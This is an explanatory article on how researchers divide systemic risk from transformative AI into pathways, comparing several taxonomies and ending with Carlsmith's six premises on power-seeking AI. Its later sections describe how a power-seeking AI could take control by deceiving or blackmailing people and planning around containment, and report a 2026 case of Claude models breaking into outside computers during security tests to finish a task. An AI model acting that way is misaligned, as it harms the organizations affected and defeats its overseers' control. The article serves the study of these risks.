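# Dividing Systemic Risk from Transformative AI into Pathways

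## What "systemic risk from transformative AI" means

Systemic risk from transformative AI is the risk that AI powerful enough to change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did seriously harms society as a whole. Researchers call the different ways this could happen pathways. An AI system could escape human control. A government or a terrorist group could use AI as a weapon, or a small group could use it to seize power. People could also gradually lose their influence as machines take over the work of the economy and the state. Researchers study these pathways separately because they start differently, and a measure that blocks one may have no effect on another.

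Bankers, lawyers and AI safety researchers mean different things by "systemic risk", and "transformative" can describe anything from a useful office tool to a new stage of civilization.

### Transformative AI

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, was preparing to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the name "transformative AI" to AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since this leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed test. AI passes it by meeting any one of these conditions:

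- It could do all the work of human scientists, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

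Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, whether or not it is conscious or thinks as people do. Two older terms are defined by ability instead. Artificial general intelligence is a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain. An AI that designed brilliant experiments and did little else would be neither, but it could still be transformative. Anyone studying the risks therefore has to consider fairly narrow systems too.

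Readers tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative" implies. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They shifted much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. People who talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually mean a far smaller change.

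In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to resolve the ambiguity by dividing the term into three levels. At every level, the technology causes practically irreversible change, meaning that no motivated group could undo it. "Narrowly transformative" AI causes such change in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. "Transformative" AI causes it across most of life, as electricity did. Only "radically transformative" AI changes the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky uses "transformative" for this highest level, which is the sense that matters for society-wide catastrophe.

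Economists prefer a threshold they can measure. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets it at growth in total factor productivity of at least three to five times the historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a stricter standard, which requires unaided machines to do every economically valuable task better than humans.

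AI in 2026 is well short of either, judging by its economic effects. Syverson (2026) examined a rise in annual US productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, about one and a half times the earlier pace. AI may not be the cause, because the acceleration began while AI investment was still small and coincided with a pandemic-era burst of new businesses and job changes. Syverson does think AI could be contributing by now. The comparison with the economists' threshold is rough, because total factor productivity is only one way of measuring productivity.

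Transformative AI looks much closer when it is defined by ability. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their median dates about a year and a half earlier for AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many economists now take the prospect seriously. Sixteen Nobel laureates joined the call to prepare in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). According to the text printed in Fortune (2026), AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

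AI's effects can lag behind its abilities for a while. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe work by the economist Ben Jones on bottlenecks that would delay these effects even if machine intelligence were unlimited: physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt the results.

### Three senses of systemic risk

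The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. In a bank run, for example, depositors rush to withdraw their money from one bank, which then cannot pay what it owes to other banks. Those banks get into trouble in turn, and soon sound businesses cannot borrow. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes a much-cited definition by the economist George Kaufman and the law professor Kenneth Scott, who describe systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". In finance, a risk is systemic when failure can spread through connected institutions, a process called contagion.

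The European Union's AI Act gives the phrase a legal meaning, and a narrower one. Article 3(65) applies to general-purpose AI models, the kind that can serve many uses and that chatbots run on. A risk must satisfy three conditions to count:

- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large.
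- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, which Article 3(64) equates with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, from the model into the products and services that other companies build on it.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Only providers of models classified as having systemic risk have to meet the Act's heavier risk management duties.

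The society-wide sense is the broadest and the one that suits a study of catastrophe. It covers any serious harm from AI to society as a whole, whatever the mechanism and however advanced the model. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) quote the Act's definition in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* but read it roughly this way, as large-scale threats to entire societies or economies, and contrast it with the financial usage.

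Hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that language models produce, show how much the meanings of "systemic risk" differ. ChatGPT once wrongly linked a Norwegian man to child murder. The error gravely harmed him but, as an isolated case, did not harm society. Society would be harmed if plausible falsehoods filled search results, news and court evidence until people no longer shared a basis of fact. Hacker and colleagues conclude that hallucinations on this scale are a systemic risk under their own broad framework, which considers scale, collective harm, irreversibility and complexity.

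Under Article 3(65), the same risk barely qualifies. In one study that Hacker and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 hallucinated 40 percent of the time and the more advanced GPT-4 29 percent. A problem that shrinks as models advance is hard to call specific to the most advanced models. One counterargument is that better models word their errors more convincingly, so people are more likely to act on them. Hacker and colleagues think this gives the risk a narrow way to qualify at best. The risk also fits the financial sense badly, because trust in shared facts can erode without one institution's failure causing another's.

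Another drawback of the legal definition for studying catastrophe is that a model can lose its classification simply because newer models have overtaken it, even though it is as dangerous as before. The society-wide sense avoids this problem but is vague. "Serious harm to society" could mean a bad decade or human extinction, so this sense also needs to distinguish harms by how much of the harm is permanent.

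### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A catastrophe that kills a great many people, wrecks economies and brings down governments is not existential if the survivors can rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take this idea from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord and divide existential catastrophe into three endpoints, the final states a pathway can lead to.

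Human extinction means that nobody is left alive, so the death of billions would not amount to it. Because people live in widely scattered places and some depend little on modern infrastructure, anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors after institutions have gone.

In an irreversible collapse, some people survive but permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilization. A collapse that lasts for centuries could still be recoverable, and recovery would not require restoring today's institutions or technology.

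Permanent disempowerment, the least familiar of the three, means that humans lose all meaningful influence over where civilization is heading and have no realistic way to regain it. They could still be numerous, healthy and rich. Handing decisions to machines does not count as permanent disempowerment as long as people can take those decisions back. The category also depends on a value judgment about which kinds of influence matter, and whose.

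The difficult part of all three claims is proving permanence. A state that has become very unlikely to be reversed is often called lock-in. Neither enormous damage nor a failure to recover by a particular date proves permanence.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the relation between the two kinds of catastrophe as a sum:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without catastrophe)

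Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints after a civilization-scale catastrophe has happened. The last term covers disempowerment that comes about gradually, with no catastrophe at any stage. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent and Q is 90 percent. Catastrophes then contribute 1 percentage point of existential risk. A 2 percent chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe would bring the total to 3 percent, and an analyst who looked only at catastrophes would miss two thirds of it.

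### Causes, pathways and endpoints

A pathway is a causal route from the development or use of AI to a catastrophe. It is easy to confuse with the conditions that trigger it and the state it ends in.

Suppose two companies are racing to release the most capable AI system. One of them cuts its safety testing short and releases a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Businesses and governments let the system run power grids, payments and communications. By the time it begins to act against people's interests, nobody can switch it off without shutting down everything that depends on it, and humans never regain control. The race is the cause, the sequence of events from the release to the loss of control is the pathway, and permanent disempowerment is the endpoint.

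None of these determines the others. The same race might lead the second company to drop the safeguards that stop its model from helping users make biological weapons. That would be a different pathway, and humanity might or might not recover from the resulting pandemic. Disempowerment could happen without a race or a rogue system, through decades of reasonable decisions to let machines handle things. Races are an example of what researchers call structural risk, which arises from incentives and can occur without anyone being malicious or incompetent. A list that includes "arms race", "engineered pandemic" and "extinction" as separate risks may be counting a single chain of events three times.

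Each link in a pathway also needs its own evidence. For a sudden disaster, Sienicki and Sienicki set out a chain in which a hazardous process has real-world effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, civilization suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. Proof that an AI system can behave dangerously in a laboratory supports the beginning of that chain but provides very little evidence for the end.

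### What a division into pathways is for

One use of dividing the risk into pathways is to estimate the total. Most people can offer only an impression when asked directly how likely an AI catastrophe is. Karnofsky made a similar complaint about surveys on when advanced AI would arrive, saying that the experts answered off the cuff and made little attempt to break the question into parts that someone could investigate. Pathways are such parts, but they give a sound total only if the analyst includes every pathway and allows for overlaps, since one course of events can involve both misuse and an AI system that slips out of control.

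Dividing systemic risk into categories also makes gaps easier to see. Uuk and colleagues began with 1,781 documents, selected 86 and drew 13 categories of systemic risk from them. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. The code has no separate category for the concentration of power or large-scale discrimination, which are both on the longer list. Companies may still have to consider such risks under the code's general provisions, but they could overlook them more easily than the four it specifies.

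Responsibility also differs by pathway. In misuse, the AI may work exactly as its developer designed it, so the questions are who used it and who gave them access. When a system pursues unintended goals, the questions are about the developer and whoever deployed it without adequate checks. Responsibility is harder to assign in a race, because a company that slows down alone may lose. The remedy probably lies with governments or an agreement among rivals. Even a good division into pathways will not always show who is responsible. Uuk and colleagues found that systemic risks rarely have a single source, and that unclear responsibility is one of the sources.

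The last use of pathways is in deciding where to work. Breaking one essential link in a pathway lowers the risk from it, though other routes to the same endpoint may stay open. Slowing a race between developers could lower the risk from several pathways at once, so a funder or government might reasonably start there. To choose well, it would also need to know how likely each pathway is and how much difference its effort could make. A list of categories does not provide this information. Uuk and colleagues, for example, listed theirs alphabetically and did not judge how plausible any of the risks were.

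## Ways of dividing the risk

Some researchers split the risk from advanced AI into three parts and others into thirteen. The parts seldom match across schemes, so a nuclear war that AI helps to start can count as misuse in one and as something quite different in another. Much of the disagreement comes from sorting by different things: what went wrong last, who was responsible, what the AI can do, or who suffers.

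### Four tests of a division

A division is most useful when its parts do not overlap, together cover the whole risk, are all of the same kind, and each call for a different response.

If pathways overlap, adding their probabilities counts some scenarios twice. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe from misuse at 4 percent and from loss of control at 5 percent. If 2 percentage points of each come from the same scenario, in which a terrorist releases an AI system that nobody can then stop, the total is 7 percent, not 9. Lists that mix causes, mechanisms and endpoints usually contain overlaps. Leaving out a pathway makes the total too low.

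A division can pass the first three tests and still be useless. In *TASRA*, the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) give the example of sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month. Every harm fits into one of the two groups, but the grouping teaches us nothing. They consider a taxonomy useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions.

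### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019 most analysts divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. In misuse, people use AI unethically, for example to produce fake videos for political disruption. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. People who worry about misuse try to keep dangerous tools away from malicious users, while people who worry about accidents try to make systems more robust and easier to understand. Both categories are broad. An overview of misuse from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, counts a takeover by a power-seeking AI as an accident. It counts an extinction-level war as misuse if the AI systems in it do what their operators want.

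Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the terms "misuse" and "accident" direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. The important causes often lie further back. On one account, Europe's railways helped cause the First World War, even though they ran as intended and nobody misused them. In this account, their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all.

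AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to find hidden submarines and missiles, even a country with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a third perspective, structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. Talk of accidents and misuse tends to assume that one person could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. A structural explanation applies when changing that person's behavior would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

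Later schemes kept three parts but changed what they contain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, which differs from both the financial definition and the EU's. It covers two of these risks, the effects on labor markets and on human autonomy. It has no separate heading for war or the concentration of power.

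Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Manipulation, for example, fits more than one. They discuss it under malicious use, but some of the harm comes from companion apps that make users dependent without anyone intending it. They also note that an AI system could manipulate people to escape oversight, which would belong under loss of control, a risk they classify as a malfunction.

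Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort risks by who or what is mainly responsible: people in misuse, the AI system in misalignment, and the interaction of many people and systems in systemic risk. Within systemic risk, they borrow the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. They treat races, accidents, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate as "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of risk more likely and more severe, rather than as separate categories.

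Treating a race as an amplifier removes a common source of double counting, because a race can precede almost any AI catastrophe. Some double counting remains, since misuse could, for example, corrupt an AI system's training and leave it misaligned. Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to be mixtures of pathways.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, made the race a category. Their four are malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, which they describe as intentional, structural, accidental and internal causes. The scheme does well on the test of different responses:

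- For malicious use, they suggest restricting access to the most dangerous models.
- For races, they suggest safety regulation and international coordination.
- For organizational risks, they suggest audits and better information security.
- For rogue AIs, they put more weight on technical research into control.

The four categories overlap too much, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Competition leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and a malicious person gets hold of it. That chain runs through three of the four categories. The paper also counts the deliberate release of an uncontrolled AI agent as malicious use, although the world would then face much the same problem as with any other rogue AI.

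### Sorting by who is accountable

Critch and Russell avoid overlap by using a decision tree. They borrow the method from safety engineers, who trace every way a system can fail by splitting each possibility into exhaustive branches. Starting from any society-wide harm that AI has helped to cause, an analyst answers up to five questions about the people who created the technology:

1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for it? If not, the harm is a case of diffusion of responsibility.
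2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, this is willful indifference.
5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, this is criminal weaponization, and if so, state weaponization.

The tree puts every harm into exactly one of six types, and all six are of the same kind. It also includes disasters without a culprit. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. Critch and Russell imagine a worse case, a "production web" of fully automated companies that trade with one another, need nothing from humans and slowly use up the resources that people live on. No single company would be responsible, so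 auditing companies one at a time might not prevent it. Critch and Russell propose institutions that monitor the automated economy as a whole.

The drawback is that all five questions concern the creators. If a terrorist builds a weapon with the help of a commercial chatbot, the case belongs under "worse than expected" or willful indifference, depending on what the company foresaw, unless the analyst counts the terrorist as one of the chatbot's creators. The tree also doesn't separate risks by mechanism. AI systems could take control through diffusion of responsibility, error or indifference, so nobody could read the probability of a takeover off the tree. The tree is more useful to a legislator deciding whom to regulate than to a forecaster.

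### Lists of dangers

Other schemes are lists that aren't sorted by any single principle. In a 2018 talk at Stanford, *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe named six extreme challenges for governance: mass labor displacement, extreme inequality, a world market dominated by a few firms, stronger authoritarian rule, shifts in national power, and strategic instability. His research agenda for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, from the same year, has a similar list and adds an AI race that sacrifices safety and other values.

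The items are not independent. Labor displacement can cause inequality, and shifts in national power can cause instability. Dafoe (2022) later grouped the dangers into four clusters:

- inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism
- war between great powers
- the problems of control, alignment and political order
- the erosion of values through competition

Uuk and colleagues also list 50 sources of risk alongside their 13 categories. A source is something that contributes to a harm, such as races between developers, terrorists' access to powerful AI, or "algorithmic monoculture", in which so many people rely on the same model that its failure affects them all. Separating sources from harms should help meet the test that all parts be of one kind, but some items appear in both lists. Arms races are part of the "security" risk, while geopolitical competition is a source. The "control" risk consists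 of AI acting against human interests because of misalignment, among other reasons, and misaligned objectives are also a source.

The 13 categories also differ in kind. "Warfare" is a way of causing harm, "governance" is a failure to prevent it, and "irreversible change" describes how long the harm lasts. Uuk and colleagues present the taxonomy as a first version.

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI divides risk into two levels. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies start from broad types of risk, such as risks to public health, public security and fundamental rights. These are sorted by what is harmed. The second level is four specified risks, including cyber offense and loss of control. Companies must always assess these four, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

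The four specified risks are a mixture of weapons, methods and events, but an evaluator can test a model for the abilities involved in each. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that safety benchmarks are emerging for risks of this kind. Concentration of power would be much harder to test for in this way, because it depends heavily on who controls the model. That may help explain why the code does not specify it.

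Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed five categories on his website in January 2026: the autonomy of AI systems, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and indirect effects. Splitting misuse in two is sensible because a terrorist and a would-be dictator want different things from AI, and a safeguard against one may not work against the other. The catch-all category, "indirect effects", helps make the list complete but is too broad to help in choosing a response.

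| Scheme | Sorts mainly on | Parts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | How the harm came about | Accidents, misuse, structure | Structure can lie behind both of the others |
| Dafoe's 2018 agenda | Challenges for governments | Seven challenges | Some challenges cause others |
| Critch and Russell | What the creators expected and intended | Six types | Users and mechanisms drop out of view |
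| Hendrycks and colleagues | Causes | Malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, rogue AIs | A race can set off the other three |
| Uuk and colleagues | Areas of harm | 13 categories, plus 50 sources | Some items are both risk and source |
| EU code of practice | Dangers that a model's abilities create | Four specified risks | Power concentration is not among them |
| Grey and Segerie | Who or what is responsible | Misuse, misalignment, systemic risks | Most real cases are mixtures |
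| Bengio and colleagues | How the harm came about | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Manipulation falls under more than one |
| Amodei | Types of danger | Five categories | The last is a catch-all |

None of these schemes passes all four tests, but many uses don't require all four. A company checking for neglected dangers can tolerate categories that overlap, but not missing risks. Anyone who wants to add up probabilities needs a rule for mixed cases, such as assigning each case to the event that made the catastrophe unavoidable.

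### Whether structure is a category at all

Clarke and Whittlestone argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that if structure is a perspective on risk, it makes no sense to ask how much of the total risk is structural rather than accident or misuse risk. Taking the perspective means asking how incentives make harm more likely, even when the people involved are competent and mean well, which can be done for any risk. A developer that skimps on safety to keep up with its rivals may cause an accident, and researchers who release a language model to build their reputations may give propagandists a tool to misuse. Incentives contribute to the risk in both cases, so there is no separate structural portion to measure.

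Shares of a risk assigned to separate causes can add up to more than the whole risk. Suppose the chance of some disaster is 10 percent. Ending the race between developers would cut it to 4 percent, and making every engineer careful would cut it to 3 percent. The race then accounts for 6 percentage points and carelessness for 7, a total of 13. Disasters that need both causes are counted twice, because removing either cause would prevent them. Clarke and Whittlestone recommend asking how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. In the example, ending the race would reduce the risk by 6 points, and making every engineer careful would reduce it by 7.

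Their argument leaves room for a narrower category of scenarios that require neither malice nor incompetence. For example, competent companies might hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse cannot compete, or AI might undermine nuclear deterrence in the way Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. Clarke and Whittlestone agree that such cases are neither accidents nor misuse. An analyst could reserve the word "structural" for them and estimate their share of the total risk. The estimate would be meaningful, but it would depend on how much carelessness the analyst accepts before calling a case an accident.

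Researchers have added to the confusion by using "structural" to describe both a perspective and a category of risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote of a perspective, but slides by Dafoe (2019) list eight "structural sources of risk" under the heading "Structural Risks from Artificial Intelligence". The eight include high uncertainty, unclear responsibility and competitive incentives. All are conditions that could make many catastrophes more likely, rather than catastrophes themselves, so they fit a perspective better than a category.

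*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) further divides structural risk into prior structural causes, prior system causes and harmful feedback loops. Kilian too links these to misuse and system failures rather than treating them as separate.

### Whether a catastrophe can be an accident

Krueger (2023) objected to the word "accident" in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), arguing that it excuses developers. In Krueger's view, if a company builds a system that might escape control and it does escape, the company has ignored an obvious danger. Krueger wrote in the discussion that followed that "a known side-effect is not an accident".

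Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" can have the opposite effect when it describes a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah thought the word "structural" excused everyone, because it suggests that no particular person or organization did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still thought structural risk was often the better description of reality.

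Steven Byrnes, who also took part in the discussion, pointed out that the official commission on the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. He also defended the distinction as useful in practice, because newcomers often assume that AI could kill everyone only if somebody wanted it to, and they need a term for the case in which nobody does.

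Shah and Byrnes are right that an accident can be somebody's fault. Krueger has a stronger case against using only two categories, because much of what people fear from AI lies between a deliberate attack and an unforeseeable mishap. A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggests a scale from the law that covers this middle ground:

- Intent: the person wants the harm.
- Oblique intent: the harm is a known side effect of what the person wants.
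- Recklessness: the person knows that the harm might happen.
- Negligence: the person should have known that it might happen.
- Accident: nobody could have expected the person to know.

On this scale, a developer that warned of a danger, went ahead without adequate safeguards and then caused the catastrophe would be guilty of at least recklessness. The scale also reveals a gap in Critch and Russell's tree. Their third question is about what the creators expected, not what they should have expected, so negligence and pure accident both count as "worse than expected". But the scale measures only one person's or company's state of mind, so it cannot distinguish a pandemic from an AI takeover and is of little help when the harm comes from thousands of separate decisions.

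### One crash in three schemes

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed the car's vision system. Engineers had switched the braking system off because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad next to competitors' vehicles, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

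The crash is a good test of the schemes because its causes are unusually well known, though one death is far from a society-wide catastrophe.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to show why "accident" is an inadequate label in the division into accidents, misuse and structure. The label seems to fit because the car failed to stop and nobody meant to hurt anyone. More capable engineers might have helped, but the pressure to take risks would have remained, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe stress the structural causes.

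Critch and Russell's tree classifies the crash differently. Uber was clearly accountable for the car, and it presumably expected self-driving cars to have a major impact on society. The classification then depends on what the engineers believed. If they understood that disabling the brake put people in serious danger, the crash was a case of willful indifference. If they had persuaded themselves that the car was safe enough without the brake, the outcome was "worse than expected".

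In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, the crash could count as an organizational risk, because a company with a strong safety culture would not have let its engineers make that tradeoff. It could equally well count as part of the AI race, because the engineers were worried about competitors.

The choice of label affects what people do next. Someone who sees the Uber case only as a technical accident will want better software, which would have done little good because the software had already detected the victim. Willful indifference calls for outside audits and professional standards, and a race calls for rules that bind every competitor. Audits, standards and binding rules could all have helped at Uber, so an analyst who had to pick one category would have risked neglecting the other causes.

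### Profiles instead of categories

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids that choice by describing each risk along seven dimensions:

- Intent: whether someone means to cause harm.
- Competency: whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful.
- Entity: whether humans, AI systems or both bring about the harm.
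- Polarity: whether the harm comes from one agent or from the interaction of several.
- Linearity: whether it follows a direct chain or involves feedback loops and cascades.
- Reach: whether it stays mainly with those directly involved or spills over to others.
- Order: whether it is a direct effect of AI or a consequence of some earlier effect.

Chin applies these distinctions to six risks. An attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is intentional, and a competent AI helps a human carry it out by a direct route. Cyber offense has the same profile, except that an AI might act without a human. Gradual loss of control is unintentional, involves many agents and does not follow a direct chain. Geopolitical conflict over AI is a second-order risk because the harm comes from the tensions that a race creates, not from the use of AI.

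Describing risks along several dimensions lets analysts match safeguards to a single dimension. For example, checking customers' identities helps against any kind of intentional harm, and mapping how AI agents interact helps wherever there are several of them. An analyst who meets an unfamiliar risk can describe it along these dimensions and look up safeguards that suit it.

Some of the ratings are open to question. Chin rates the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as "internalized", meaning that the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved, but an engineered pandemic would mostly kill bystanders. Chin also rates the AI's competency in gradual loss of control as "variable" in the detailed discussion but "competent" in the summary. Chin accepts that the choice of dimensions is subjective and does not estimate probabilities. Estimating one for every profile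 would be a large task, since six dimensions with two values each and one with three allow 192 combinations. The method is therefore better suited to choosing safeguards than to dividing the total risk.

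## Accidents and AI systems that take control

People often put a trading program that crashes a market and an AI system that escapes its operators to gain power in the same category, "accidents", because nobody wanted either to happen. The two dangers need separate estimates. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares ordinary failures to a nuclear meltdown. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not adapt to the cleanup, whereas a capable system that seeks power would plan around attempts to contain it.

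Here, a system is "seeking" an outcome if it finds another route to that outcome when operators block one. The term describes behavior and does not imply consciousness or malice.

### How a local fault spreads

Most AI failures stay small because something contains them, such as a person who notices the fault, a delay, or a competitor whose system still works. A fault becomes dangerous to society when these buffers are missing.

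In what the sociologist Charles Perrow called tightly coupled systems, one part affects the next so quickly that nobody has time to step in. The flash crash of May 6, 2010 is an example. According to the US market regulators' joint investigation, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on a US share index. The company set it to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves. That raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one stretch of 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. The fall in prices then spread from futures to individual shares.

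The programs were far simpler than today's AI, and the fund's program followed its instructions. Its designers had treated volume as a sign of how many willing buyers there were, which is usually reasonable. That afternoon, much of the volume came from programs trading with one another. Prosecutors later also blamed a London trader who had placed fake orders.

Testing each program separately would probably not have revealed the problem. The same difficulty applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A thousand agents form 499,500 possible pairs, not counting larger groups.

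Having several competing companies doesn't protect against a failure if they all rely on the same model. Suppose ten payment companies each use AI to detect fraud, and each system has a 1 percent chance per year of wrongly blocking every payment. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion if they fail independently, but one in a hundred if they share a model that fails everywhere at once. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, so a company that checked only its own system would see no difference. Buying from different suppliers helps less than it seems if the suppliers trained their models on similar data with similar methods.

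### What would make accidental harm permanent

The flash crash lasted minutes. An automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Most shares returned to roughly their earlier prices within half an hour, and the exchanges canceled the most extreme trades. They could do this because the damage was mainly wrong prices, and people broadly agreed on the right ones.

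Accidental harm would last longer if it destroyed the means of repair. Restarting a power grid requires communications, which require power. If AI systems ran both and one fault disabled both, engineers would have to restart them by hand, and after decades of automation few people might know how. Repeated failures could also wear down a society faster than it recovers.

Most such accidents would still fall well short of an existential catastrophe. An AI system that fails passively does not seek out survivors in places that never depended on it or interfere with people who rebuild. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, the chance of avoiding all three permanent endpoints after a catastrophe should therefore be higher for accidents than for takeovers. The exception is an accident that starts something worse, such as a nuclear war.

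Governments and companies also learn from accidents. Carlsmith describes "corrective feedback loops", in which a harmful incident leads to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States. Carlsmith gives these feedback loops as a reason to think that humans might contain even power-seeking AI. They are a stronger reason for optimism about passive accidents, because a faulty grid controller will not hide its faults from investigators.

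### From malfunction to power-seeking

The case for treating takeover separately starts from the hypothesis that a system can usually pursue almost any goal better with more money, more computing power and no risk of being switched off. A system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to gain power even if nobody had built it to seek power.

Carlsmith lists many ways an AI system might take control. It could pay, deceive or blackmail people, and its copies might coordinate better than human groups do. It might also rely mainly on peaceful means, making itself valuable by selling useful services. Humans would simply be competitors for resources or obstacles to its plan, so it could do all this without hating them.

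Real incidents can be hard to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

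The error suggests an ordinary accident. According to criticism that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later retreated from that statement. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

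Both explanations can be true, since the error gave the models an opportunity and the models used it. But breaking into a computer to finish an assigned task is different from accumulating power and defending it against correction. Anyone estimating the two risks separately could therefore count a case as an accident if the system exceeds its limits but stops when its operators intervene, and as an attempted takeover if it works to prevent them from intervening.

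### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, broke the risk of takeover by 2070 into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The claims concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

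| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Probability that all claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
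| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

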